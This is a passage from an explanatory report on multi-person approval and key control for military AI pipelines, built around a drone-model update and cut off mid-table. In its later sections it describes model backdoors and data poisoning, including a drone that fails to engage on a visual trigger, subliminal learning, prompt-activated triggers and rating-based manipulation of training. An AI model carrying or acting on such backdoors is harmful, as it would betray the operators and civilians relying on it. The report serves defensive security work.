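A real system replaces 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key. For a quorum of m, it uses a curve with m − 1 random coefficients, so three-of-five sharing needs f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the key. Any m shares (xᵢ, yᵢ) recover it:

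s = Σ yᵢ · Π xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ) (mod p),

where the product runs over the other shares in the group. For the first two shares above, this gives 10 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

The arithmetic is sound, but the scheme still depends on trusting the people and machines that handle the key and its shares. The dealer knows the whole key, and an officer can submit a false share. If the second officer gives 3 instead of 2, the formula produces 20 − 3 = 17, which reduces to 6, and nobody can tell from the wrong result who lied. Extended versions of the scheme let everyone check a share against published values. A share is also only a number and, unlike an approval record, doesn't specify an action, context or expiry time. So once two officers have entered their shares for a test, the machine that received them can use the key for anything.

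### Using the key without rebuilding it

Rebuilding the key briefly puts all of it on one machine. If that machine's administrator copies it, she can decrypt every later model without anyone else's approval. Rebuilding is probably acceptable only in rare emergencies, on an offline computer that several people watch and then wipe.

Threshold decryption avoids the problem because the officers use their shares without combining them. The same three shares illustrate this, with the remaining calculations done modulo 23. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, so their exponents behave like numbers modulo 11.

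The officers' public key is 2⁷ = 13. To wrap a data key of 9, the training service picks a random number, say 3. It computes 2³ = 8 and a mask, 13³ = 12, then multiplies the data key by the mask to get 9 × 12 = 16. It stores the pair (8, 16) and forgets the rest. Someone who knew the private key could recover the mask as 8⁷ = 12. Two officers can do so without knowing it:

1. The first officer raises 8 to the power of her share, 10, and sends the result, 3.
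2. The second officer raises 8 to the power of his share, 2, and sends the result, 18.
3. The receiving machine computes 3² / 18 = 12. (The square and the division come from the multipliers 2 and −1 in the recovery formula.)
4. It divides 16 by 12 and gets 9, the data key.

The private key, 7, never appears on any machine. Numbers this small are easy to guess, so real systems use far larger ones. The officers can also create the key jointly, so no dealer is needed. Their answers, 3 and 18, unlock only this wrapped data key, so consent to decrypt one model doesn't extend to the next. But anyone who intercepts both answers can unlock the data key, so each officer should encrypt their answer so that only the approved machine can read it.

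A third option is to keep the whole key in a hardware security module, which uses it only after enough people have identified themselves, often with smart cards and PINs. This is easier to set up than threshold decryption. However, the device's software enforces the quorum, so a flaw in that software or a way for administrators to bypass the check could let fewer people than required use the key.

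| Method | Where the whole key exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the key from shares | On one machine, each time people use it | That machine's administrator can copy it |
| Threshold decryption | Nowhere, if the officers create it jointly | More complex software, and each officer has to take part online |
| HSM with a quorum | Inside the device and its backups | The device's software enforces the quorum |

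In all three methods, a machine ends up holding the data key and the decrypted weights. Whoever controls that machine can copy both, regardless of what happened to the approvers' key.

### The root zone and the lost election key

The internet's domain name system has depended on an HSM quorum since 2010. Its top level, the root zone, lists domains such as .org and is digitally signed so that computers can detect forged entries. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, manages a master key that signs the keys used to sign the root zone. It keeps the HSMs in safes at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, called crypto officers, and three of them are needed to use the key there. A separate group of seven people holds shares for the encrypted backup, and five of them are needed to recover it.

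ICANN normally holds a filmed key ceremony every three months, where the officers hand over their smart cards and the HSM signs enough material for the next quarter. Four officers at a site can miss a ceremony without stopping it. Regular ceremonies also reveal a lost card while other cards remain. When the pandemic restricted travel in 2020, ICANN let officers take part remotely and prepared nine months of signatures at once.

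The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which represents the people who design such schemes, had no spare keyholders in its 2025 election. It used Helios, a voting system in which trustees jointly decrypt the result. All three trustees had to take part, so that no two could collude to read individual votes. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement copied in *When your security is too secure*. Nobody could decrypt the result, and the IACR had to repeat a month of voting for seven posts, heise online's *WTF* reports. For the new election, it chose a quorum of two out of three.

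If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, a three-of-three quorum fails 5.9% of the time and a two-of-three quorum about 0.12%. However, a two-of-three quorum allows two trustees to collude without the third. The IACR's original rule was reasonable because it protected the secret ballot as well as three people can, but it could not tolerate an ordinary mistake.

Losing a decryption key is worse than losing a signing key. When an approver loses a signing key, the others can change the policy file and carry on, but no agreement among them can decrypt the weights without the decryption key. The IACR could ask its members to vote again, whereas the drone programme would have to repeat a run of 7,680 GPU-hours, and the developer of a large language model might lose months of work.

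The drone programme should test all five shares every few months by decrypting a dummy file. If one share is missing, the remaining holders can create a new set for the same key. They must then destroy the old shares, because any three of them could still reconstruct the key. Backups need at least as large a quorum as everyday use, as ICANN's do, because a thief will otherwise target the backup.

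### Releasing the key to an attested machine

A busy service may restart many times a day, and three people can't gather for every restart. An alternative is to release the data key to any machine that can prove it is running approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper that Anthropic wrote with an AI security company, describes how to do this with a trusted execution environment (TEE):

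1. The host machine copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key into the TEE.
2. The TEE creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the public key and a digest of the running software.
3. The TEE sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to a key service.
4. The service compares the digest with its policy. If they match, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
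5. The TEE recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in memory that the host can't read.

The temporary private key never leaves the TEE, so an eavesdropper on the host sees only encrypted data. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, in its documentation for this kind of system, requires the attestation to include a fresh random number chosen by the verifier, so that nobody can replay an old attestation. It also requires the service to refuse any mismatch.

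No person approves anything in these five steps, so the policy itself has to require the quorum. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example of a policy that doesn't, an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights, and grants himself access with "a simple policy edit". He can then read the weights using one stolen account, even though the encryption and the TEE work as intended.

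In the drone programme, the key service should therefore accept a policy only if a quorum has signed it. For a server that runs the model for internal tests, the service would release the data key if

the attestation is valid and fresh, and its software digest is on a list that three approvers have signed.

Moving a model to another network would also require three approvals that name the model and the destination. As a further precaution for risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. Two people could be responsible for connecting it.

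The approval control also depends on the software inside the TEE, which must be able to read the weights and could therefore leak them. The paper recommends that the parties each compile the program from source and compare the results, much like an in-toto threshold of two.

Where the key service runs also affects who can get around it:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
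| The cloud provider's own service | Often supports attestation already | A stolen administrator account can change the policy |
| A machine that the model owner controls | The cloud account can't change the policy | The owner must build it securely and protect its network connection |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

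The last option is hard to combine with key shares. If the wrapping key never leaves the TEE, the approvers can't hold shares of it. Software in the TEE has to count their signatures instead, so the quorum again depends on software. A failure that wiped the protected memory could also destroy the only key, with the same result as the IACR's lost key. The programme would want at least two such services in different buildings.

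Products for this purpose are beginning to appear. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a model provider encrypts its model, keeps the key on its own premises and releases the key to a customer's machine after attestation. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside TEEs, has published an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. Under this standard, a "key broker" issues a single-use challenge, checks that the attestation answers it and seals the key to that one workload, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The model's builder approves the conditions and can later withdraw access.

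Whether the Weight Custody Manifest supports quorums is unconfirmed. Help Net Security mentions no minimum number of people who must sign the conditions, so one person at the builder may be able to set them. A buyer should ask OPAQUE before relying on the standard for dual control.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. However, the 91 tests published so far use made-up certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks, so passing them shows only that the code follows the protocol. The broker also cannot detect when an attacker is using a signing key extracted from a chip, because the attacker's signatures are valid.

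### Anthropic's controls on its own weights

Anthropic began using a two-person rule for weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system much like the company's 2023 proposal, in which a second person approves each request for a limited time. The employee making the request must also log in with a physical security key. The two-person rule was one of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers.

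The rule makes it less likely that one stolen account exposes the weights. Anthropic claims less protection against its own staff. It excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that these protections have to meet, and defines them to include anyone who has standing access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process weights. The standard therefore doesn't address betrayal by most of the people who use the two-party system. A drone programme worried about recruited insiders needs a stricter version, in which each approval covers one file and one operation. Anthropic also wrote that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It didn't say how many there were, and even one could matter because an attacker could use it to get around the controls.

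Anthropic's less common measure is a limit on outgoing data, called an egress limit. Model weights are large, so a thief needs either a fast connection or a lot of time. For a model of S bytes and a connection that carries B bits a second, copying takes

t = 8S / B.

An illustrative model of 2 terabytes has 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, copying it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, which gives a security team almost two days to notice. The same calculation gives very different results for other models and speeds:

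| Outgoing limit | 2-terabyte model | The same model, compressed to a quarter | 200-megabyte drone model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 16 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 27 minutes |

A thief may accept a small loss of quality from compression, so the limit should be based on the size of a compressed copy. It must also apply to all connections combined, since ten separate lines of 100 megabits per second would cut the transfer time from 44 hours to under five. A patient attacker might use only a tenth of the allowance and hide the transfer among legitimate traffic for 18 days.

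For a small vision model, the limit offers almost no protection, so the drone programme would have to rely on encryption and on controlling who can send any file out. Even for its large models, Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025. It expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, and said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

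### Requirements in SL5 and RAND's work

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report strongly recommends TEEs for SL4 and SL5 where they are available. The TEE should resist physical attack, create and store the key that encrypts the weights, and run only code that was specified, audited and signed in advance.

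*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into a draft list of controls. It builds on NIST's SP 800-53 and adds detail to AC-3(2), the optional enhancement for dual authorization. Organisations still choose which actions need dual authorization, but under the draft they should concentrate on operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys. Enforcement should be technical, either by splitting the key or through software that requires several people's authorization. A programme could meet this with Shamir's shares, threshold decryption or a signature-counting gate, although these require different degrees of trust in administrators.

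The draft also requires at least one "custodian", someone with the highest of five internal clearances, for any operation on weights. A two-of-five quorum doesn't meet this rule, since two ordinary approvers could act together. One solution is to encrypt the data key in two layers, one with a key that every custodian holds and the other with a key split two-of-five among all the approvers. Decryption then requires a custodian and one other approver. This lowers availability. If two of the five approvers are custodians and each person is away 10% of the time, the programme can't decrypt the weights about 1% of the time, compared with 0.05% under the two-of-five quorum alone.

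Further controls are meant to protect the weights if the quorum fails. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Only signed code may run there, and hardware caps the outgoing data rate even if an attacker has taken over the software. Anything too large for the cap has to leave on encrypted disks. Two cleared people must always be present in the equipment rooms. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they haven't yet decided what the cap should be.

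No law requires any of this. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force warns that private employers may not be able to vet staff well enough without government help, which is one reason it wants dual authorization. An armed force has its own clearance system, so it is better placed to vet its people.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is a later report that covers a less demanding level. It proposes 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which RAND considers feasible within six to twelve months. These controls are also adapted from SP 800-53, so an organisation that adopts them should check that its list includes AC-3(2). The check is worthwhile because the controls for deployed models' weights in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* include encryption, secure servers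 and role-based access, but not approval from a second person.

### Weights in use during training

Encryption protects weights in storage, but every training step uses and changes them. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too slow and immature even for running a large model, and training one takes far more computation. During the drone update, usable weights therefore sit in the memory of 64 GPUs for about 120 hours.

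A quorum can decide whether a training run starts, which machines receive the key and what happens to the saved checkpoints, but it can't approve every training step. The run also has to be able to restart without people, so software needs automatic access to the checkpoints for as long as the run lasts.

The programme can let training machines reopen checkpoints without the approvers, but only until the run ends. Each time a machine saves a checkpoint, it encrypts the file with a new data key and stores two encrypted copies of that key, one under the approvers' key and one under a key that belongs only to this run. After a crash, the key service uses the run's key to unlock the latest checkpoint for attested machines with the same run number. When the run ends, the service destroys the run's key, so only the approvers can open the finished weights.

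Requiring several people to decrypt the weights works only if no unencrypted copy remains elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that training a model outside a TEE produces unencrypted weights. They suggest either hardening the training machines and destroying the unencrypted copies afterwards, or training inside a TEE and encrypting the weights before they leave. Destroying every copy is hard because an engineer may have put one on a test server and a nightly backup may have picked up another. Training in a TEE avoids the clean-up but depends on the hardware.

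That hardware doesn't yet protect against the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the main processor to isolate their memory, and that chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. They also describe "composition attacks", in which an attacker who controls the host machine runs a series of individually permitted operations that together leak data. Signing each operation doesn't prevent this, so the chip would also have to check the order of the operations, or run only larger blocks of code that somebody has analysed as a whole.

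Strict isolation also limits where training can take place. Machines training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, and the SL5 draft forbids direct network links between enclaves in different buildings. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible. One idea, which they call speculative, is to carry updates between sites once a day on encrypted disks. The drone run fits in one building, so this restriction would hardly affect it.

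### Internal use, transfer and publication

"Release" can mean several things, and the quorum's power afterwards depends on which one the approvers have signed for.

| | Internal deployment | Transfer to a government network | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run the model | The developer's own servers | The receiving agency | Anyone |
| What the developer's quorum controls afterwards | Key release at each restart | Usually only future versions | Nothing |
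| What the developer can do about a mistake | Stop the servers and withdraw the key | Ask the agency to delete the model | Publish a warning |

In internal deployment, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and users see only the model's outputs. If the approvers change their minds, they can remove the software from the approved list, and the key service will refuse the next request. They must also shut down the servers that already hold the weights in memory.

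Transferring the weights to a government network involves a second organisation. Suppose a contractor trains the drone model and hands it to the armed force. A courier could carry the encrypted weights on a disk while the key travels separately. The contractor's approvers would consent to the handover, and the force's approvers would check the digest and accept the file. A classified network probably has no connection to the contractor, so the contractor's key service can't check attestations there or withdraw access. The force therefore has to run its own key service with its own quorum.

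Sending the model to the aircraft weakens control over it further. A drone may have to start up without a radio link, so it needs a key on board. The programme can store a separate key in a security chip on each aircraft, so that an enemy can't use one drone's key to read another's files. But every drone decrypts the same model, so if an enemy extracts the weights from one captured aircraft, changing the keys in the rest of the fleet won't make those weights secret again.

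A developer that releases weights publicly gives up all control over them. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports Microsoft and NVIDIA's warning that, once others hold the weights, the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". Users can remove the model's safety training, and may weaken it by accident when they fine-tune or compress the model. Security companies wrote in a separate study of hidden backdoors that the original developer "cannot control every copy or subsequent modification". Users can still check the developer's signature to confirm that a file is the original, but the signature doesn't stop anyone from running an altered one.

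None of these mistakes can be fully undone once the weights have left protected memory, because a copy works as well as the original and can be used without further permission. An expired approval or a destroyed key stops only people who haven't yet decrypted the weights. Similarly, OPAQUE's option to withdraw access doesn't help if someone has already got the weights out of the TEE.

Publication should therefore require a higher threshold than internal use, perhaps four of five approvers and a waiting period of several days. A wrongful refusal delays publication, but the approvers can reverse it the next week. The higher threshold adds little protection if three approvers can already decrypt the weights onto an ordinary computer, since those three could publish them. For internal use, the key service should release the data key only to attested machines whose software never exports the weights,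 and no group smaller than the publication threshold should be able to obtain the key by combining shares.

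## Which pipeline stages can and cannot be covered

The gates in the drone programme differ in how much of a change approvers can examine. At some stages, they can read everything that changes. At others, they can specify the exact file but can't read what matters inside it, so the gate controls only which file passes. Some ways of changing the drone's behaviour don't go through any gate.

| Stage | Gate | What the gate controls | What approval establishes | What it leaves unknown |
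|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Two-person review | The whole change | Two people accepted these exact lines | Whether they noticed every effect |
| Outside libraries | Approved digests | The container | The team chose this version | What most of the code does |
| Training data | Signed manifest | The container | Nobody has altered the records since signing | Whether the records contain poison |
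| Base model | Digest in the job manifest | The container | Training started from this file | How its maker trained it |
| Run settings | Signed job manifest | The whole change | The run kept to these settings and limits | What the model will learn under them |
| Finished weights | Release quorum | The container | The file came from the approved run | How the model behaves in untested conditions |
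| Installation | Signature check on the aircraft | The whole change | The aircraft has the released file | Whether somebody has tampered with the check |
| Prompts and runtime settings | Usually none | Nothing | Nothing | Who changed them, and why |
| Retrieval data and tools | Usually none | Nothing | Nothing | What the system will read or do next |
| Learning after deployment | None | Nothing | Nothing | How far the model has drifted from the approved one |
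| Copies trained on outside hardware | None | Nothing | Nothing | Whether such copies exist |

Where a gate controls only the container, requiring more signatures adds little knowledge of the contents, because the additional approvers can't read the file either. Better evidence about the contents would help more. Prompts and runtime settings are the easiest gap to close, since they are usually short text files that people can read.

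### Base models with unknown histories

The drone update starts from the force's own current model, but many military systems will start from a model that a company or a stranger trained. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security, tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to build their own mainly where security or mission requirements rule that out.

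Such a model may already contain a backdoor. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. Checking the digest of a downloaded copy of R1 would not have revealed this flaw, because a matching digest only shows that the copy is identical to the original.

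The supplier's data filters make such attacks harder but not impossible. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If the result of the 250-document study holds for much larger models, a backdoor requires about 287,000 poisoned tokens. To get that many past the filter, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as many, or 287 million tokens in about 250,000 documents. That is only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens on which a very large model might train. Planting that many documents is a lot of work for one person but probably not for an intelligence service.

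Testing has similar limits. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works normally until it sees a particular visual marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage the target. Approvers could test it on thousands of images without showing it the marker. Tests that examine a model's internals can often find backdoors that behavioural tests miss, but they require the weights. A buyer can run them on a downloaded model but not on one the supplier hosts.

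Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's outputs. The drone programme could run a second vehicle detector from a different developer and ask a person to decide when the two disagree. This needs more computing power on the aircraft, and both developers may have trained on the same poisoned public data.

### Exact data with an unknown effect

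Even if approvers read every record in a dataset, they may not be able to tell what a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment:

1. The researchers gave one language model, the teacher, a trait by telling it, for example, that it was obsessed with cats.
2. They had the teacher continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Its output never mentioned cats.
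3. They fine-tuned another model, the student, on those numbers.
4. They asked the student questions about other things, such as its favourite animal. It sometimes answered "cat", and it also produced replies like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model with public weights. A separate team, Schrodi and colleagues, found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it.

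According to Banerjee and Aarne, the effect occurs only if the teacher and the student derive from the same base model. That condition is easy to meet by accident. Suppose the drone engineers want software to label the winter footage. The obvious choice is a fine-tuned copy of the current drone model, which is also the base of the new one. If the copy had a hidden fault, its labels might pass the fault on even though each label looked correct. Two approvers could check every label, find nothing wrong and sign.

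The programme can reduce this risk by using a labelling model with a different base. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample. Approvers could use that record to check that the bases differ.

It is unclear how much of this applies to drones, because the models named above all process language, while the drone's model mainly has to recognise vehicles. The effect may also depend on how engineers train the student, since the 2026 paper's title links the effect to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small add-on.

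Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects subliminal learning or two similar attacks, Phantom Transfer and the inductive backdoor. In Phantom Transfer, a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data.

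### Prompts and runtime settings

Some changes alter a system's behaviour without changing its weights, as the edit to Grok's system prompt did. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor. One person could therefore plant a backdoor through the training data, and another could activate it months later by editing the prompt.

A vision model may have no prompt, but the settings in the software around it matter just as much. Suppose the drone reports a vehicle as hostile when the model's score is at least 0.9, and 4 in 1,000 civilian trucks score that high. If 60 in 1,000 score at least 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.5 produces 15 times as many false reports. The release approvers would still see the same weights, provenance record and signatures.

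To close this gap, the programme can sign the weights and settings together in one release manifest, and the aircraft can reject any other combination. Crews need to adjust some settings in the field, for instance in fog. The manifest could allow a range for these settings, such as a threshold between 0.85 and 0.95, and the approvers should ask for test results at both ends of the range.

For models that run on a server, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to prove to users which model version and system prompt are in use. Such an attestation reveals a change, but blocks it only if the user's software stops when the proof doesn't match.

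### Retrieval data and tools

Many AI systems use retrieval while they run, meaning that software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Tools are other programs that the model can call, for example to plot a route or send a message. Retrieval and tools can both change what the system does without anyone changing the model's weights.

Suppose the drone's route planner consults a map of hospitals and schools. Someone who deletes a hospital from the map can send a drone over it, even though the planner is working as the approvers intended. The map changes slowly, so two people can sign each version, as they do for training data. They can't approve a live feed of enemy positions this way, because waiting for signatures would make the feed useless. The programme can require each source to sign its reports, which shows where a false report came from but doesn't stop the planner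 from using it.

Approvers can sign a list of the tools the model may call and the permissions of each. They can't approve every call in advance, so it makes sense to give the system as few permissions as possible. Banerjee and Aarne similarly recommend restricting models to narrow tasks and giving them only the information they need. If the route planner can suggest a route but not send it to the aircraft, the officer who sends it has a chance to catch a bad route caused by a false map entry.

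### Learning after deployment

Comparing digests works only if the weights stay fixed, and some systems keep learning in use. If a drone adjusts its own weights after each flight, the approvers' signatures cover only the version from before the first flight. After that, the weights no longer match the released digest, so the drone must either stay grounded or skip the check.

Outsiders can exploit this kind of learning without breaking into the developer's systems. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who coax a model into giving bad answers and then rate those answers "thumbs up". A developer who trains on these ratings gradually teaches the model to repeat the bad answers.

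For the drone fleet, the safest rule is that drones record new data but never learn from it on board. The programme brings the recordings back and puts them through the usual approvals for data, training and release. Under this rule, a drone can't adapt during a mission. A compromise would be to let it adjust a small separate file, such as the camera's colour correction, within signed limits and to delete that file after each flight.

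Whatever rule it chooses, the programme has to monitor the model in the field. The US military can't be assumed to do this. Three of ten officials surveyed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, didn't know whether their AI project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects are a small sample of the more than 300 under way, and some were at an early stage.

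### Copies trained on outside hardware

If an insider fine-tunes stolen weights at home, the release gate can keep the altered copy out of the fleet, but the copy could still run on a captured drone or on a cheap commercial one that accepts any file.

Staff may also use models that didn't go through the pipeline. A soldier might load a free vehicle detector onto a tablet because the official one is slow. Congress seems to have anticipated this kind of risk when it told the Defense Department to assess the risks of "authorized and unauthorized" AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern. Quorum approval can't block a model on a tablet that doesn't check for approvals. The force would have to lock down the devices it issues and search its networks for models that bypassed the pipeline.

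### The IAPS recommendations

Banerjee and Aarne sort their defences into infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and AI control, which limits the harm a model can do even if it is compromised. For dual control, the more important distinction is between measures that block a change until people approve it and measures that only help somebody notice it.

| Measure | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
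| Several people authorise each deployment | Gate | Blocks a release by one person |
| Several people authorise each change to a dataset | Gate | Blocks a change to the data by one person |
| Several people authorise each update to the data filters | Gate | Stops one person from weakening a filter |
| Write-once storage, isolated environments and narrow tasks | Restriction | Limits what staff or the model can do, without asking anyone for approval |
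| Regular comparison of the running model with a reference digest | Detection | Reveals that somebody has swapped the weights |
| Logs, training snapshots and records of where data came from | Detection | Help investigators trace a change |
| Known bad samples planted to test the filters | Detection | Reveal a filter that has stopped working |
| Data filters, and tests of the model's behaviour and internal numbers | Detection | May reveal poison or a backdoor |
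| Live monitoring of the model's outputs and reasoning | Detection | May reveal harmful behaviour, and can block it |

Most of the measures are for detection. Banerjee and Aarne don't say how many people must authorise a deployment, and don't ask for several people to approve the start of a training run. They warn that senior executives can often override security controls. If one executive can override them alone, the effective quorum for all three gates is one.

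The storage needed for snapshots depends heavily on the model's size. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save the state of the model at every training step but expect this to cause major storage problems. For a 2-terabyte model and a run of 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 200,000 terabytes. For a 200-megabyte drone model trained for the same number of steps, they would fill only 20 terabytes, about twice the size of its training footage.

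The report deliberately limits its requirements to the most advanced general-purpose models, so they would not apply to a small drone model, even though a sabotaged drone is one of its main examples. Banerjee and Aarne also consider all four kinds of defence underdeveloped.

### What US law and policy require

The main US provisions on military AI security call for protection against tampering and, in places, human approval. None appears to require two people to approve a training run or a release.

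The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual US defence policy law, was enacted on 18 December 2025 and has two relevant sections. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Defense Department 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must address threats including model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for auditing and monitoring, but it doesn't have to include dual control.

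U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defence department to write a security framework for contractors that covers insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. The framework applies to source code, weights, training data and the software that tests a model. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the framework's requirements will enter defence contract rules and the programme that certifies contractors' cybersecurity.

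Section 1513 doesn't mandate dual control either, but the department could use it to require a quorum for weights and training runs without a new law. The section directs the department to draw on NIST's 800 series, which includes the optional dual-authorization control AC-3(2). The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The department also has to weigh security against how much it would slow AI development, and a contractor could use that clause to argue against a quorum.

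The Pentagon's newest rule on software took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review as human-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. MeriTalk mentions no minimum number of reviewers, so one may be enough. Teams must also record the models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records help trace faults but don't block anything.

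The presidential memorandum of June 2026 comes closest to a rule about who may change a model. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system on which missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval, though one official could presumably give that approval.

As of mid-November 2026, Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final NDAA for fiscal 2027, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A House subcommittee's draft from May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, mainly aims at speed, and its AI provisions do not address dual control. The draft would have the Defense Department work towards deploying new AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It also calls for a registry of model versions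 and for procedures to field weapons quickly after "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context".

The Senate committee's version is more detailed. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), it would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets, and that the department track failures and near misses. These rules govern how a weapon is used more than how its model is made, so a backdoored drone could satisfy many of them until its backdoor was triggered. Liang mentions no requirement for two people to approve training or release.

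### Contractor clouds, separate networks and units in the field

A military pipeline is rarely housed in one building under one command. If a contractor's cloud hosts the model, the contractor's administrators control the machines that check the approvals. The military can require attestation and keep the list of approvers itself. It also has to decide how many approval keys the contractor may hold.

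The June memorandum affects this choice, because it requires that no company be able to prevent the use of a system that troops depend on. Let n be the number of approvers, m the quorum and c the number of keys that the contractor holds. The contractor can't block a release if

c ≤ n − m,

and it can't approve one alone if c < m. With a quorum of three out of five, the contractor may hold at most two keys. But then its two approvers and a single government official can release a model together. A force that worries about one corrupt official should also require at least two government signatures.

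Separate classified networks divide the approvers by clearance. Suppose some of the winter footage is secret and only two of the five approvers have clearance to see it. Both must then sign for the data, and if each is away 10% of the time, the quorum fails 19% of the time, compared with 0.05% when any two of the five can sign. A release that needs three informed approvers can't happen. The others could sign the digest without seeing the footage, but their signatures would mean very little. The programme should clear enough people before it sets the threshold.

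Each network also has its own copy of the policy file. If the programme removes a corrupt approver on one network, their key keeps working on the others until somebody carries the new file across. The programme would be prudent to treat a removal as unfinished until it has confirmed the change on every network.

Units without a connection have the same problem for longer. If a release approval allows installation for 30 days and the approvers find a fault the day after signing, a unit that is out of contact can go on installing the faulty model for another 29 days. If approvals lasted only three days, the unit might never receive one before it expired. The expiry date should therefore match how long units are usually out of contact. It should limit only installation, so that an expired approval doesn't ground aircraft that already have the model installed. As with an emergency override, the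 approvers could also sign several tested models in advance, for example for snow, fog and desert, and let the unit's commander choose between them.

Urgent updates put pressure on approvers. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has told officials who approve counter-drone systems to treat delay as an operational risk. These officials may give interim or time-limited approvals if tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Anyone who denies a request must give written reasons to a joint task force.

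This memorandum covers weapons against drones, not the drones' own models, and faster decisions may well save lives. But if the drone programme also required written reasons only for refusals, refusing would take more paperwork than approving. All five approvers would feel the same pressure, so a higher quorum wouldn't correct for it. Requiring written reasons for approvals too would be fairer. An interim approval should also name one exact model, one unit and a period of a few days.

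The same memorandum says that the services won't repeat a weapons safety review unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Somebody has to decide whether a model's new weights count as a material change, and an officer who makes that decision alone can skip the review. The drone programme could treat every new digest as a material change unless two approvers agree otherwise.

### The drone update from code to aircraft

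Suppose that the programme has built every gate described so far for code, data, training and release, and that nobody can switch one off alone. It hasn't yet put the runtime settings into the signed release. One person can still affect the winter update at several steps:

| Step | Can one person still alter it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer changes the training code | No | Two people approve the exact lines |
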